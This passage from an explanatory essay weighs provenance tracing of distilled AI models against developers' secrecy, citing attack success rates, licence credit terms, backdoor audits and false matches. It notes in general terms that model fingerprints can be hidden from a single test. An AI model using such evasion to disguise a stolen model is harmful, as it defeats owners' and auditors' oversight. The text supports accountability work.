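The same techniques would help a developer protect a product and help a thief disguise a stolen model. Which use matters more depends partly on whether the developer needs secrecy.

Security is a good reason to change a student's features but a weaker reason to conceal its teacher. Against attacks that tried to make the face recogniser choose a particular wrong person, Wang and colleagues' defence cut the success rate from 92.6% to 30.87%. The attacks used the teacher's weights, so the protection came from the change in features and would remain if the owner named the teacher publicly. But attacks that aimed for any wrong person still succeeded 91.45% of the time. Secrecy might add some protection for an owner who can't stop these attacks.

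An owner can reasonably keep the teacher secret for commercial reasons when the teacher's licence allows it, since competitors have no general right to know. But some licences require credit. Kuditipudi and colleagues cite Meta's terms, which require products that use its models to carry the notice "Built with Meta Llama 3". A developer who accepts such terms can't reasonably claim that the teacher's identity is a trade secret. Even where the public has no right to know, an owner could tell an auditor in confidence which teacher a product uses, so that the auditor can check for inherited backdoors.

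A company can want both secrecy and tracing. Mistral had an obvious reason to want copies of its leaked model traced, but when Zhu and colleagues tested that model, they confirmed that it was itself derived from Meta's Llama-2-70B.

Tracing can also harm people who have copied nothing. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that separately trained models with similar training data can behave more alike than a model and its real descendant. A developer wrongly accused because of such a resemblance would have no trace to erase. Before accusing anyone publicly, an owner should therefore use a test with a known, very low rate of false matches, even if it misses some real copies.

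The expense of removing a fingerprint gives tracing some advantage for large language models, where the stakes are highest. People copy these models largely to avoid the expense of training them, so they would gain much less from theft if erasing the fingerprint required spending most of that money again. The owner of a small image classifier, by contrast, can retrain every layer in an afternoon. Hiding the fingerprint from one test takes little effort for either kind of model, so an investigator with legal access to a suspect model's weights should examine them as well as its answers.
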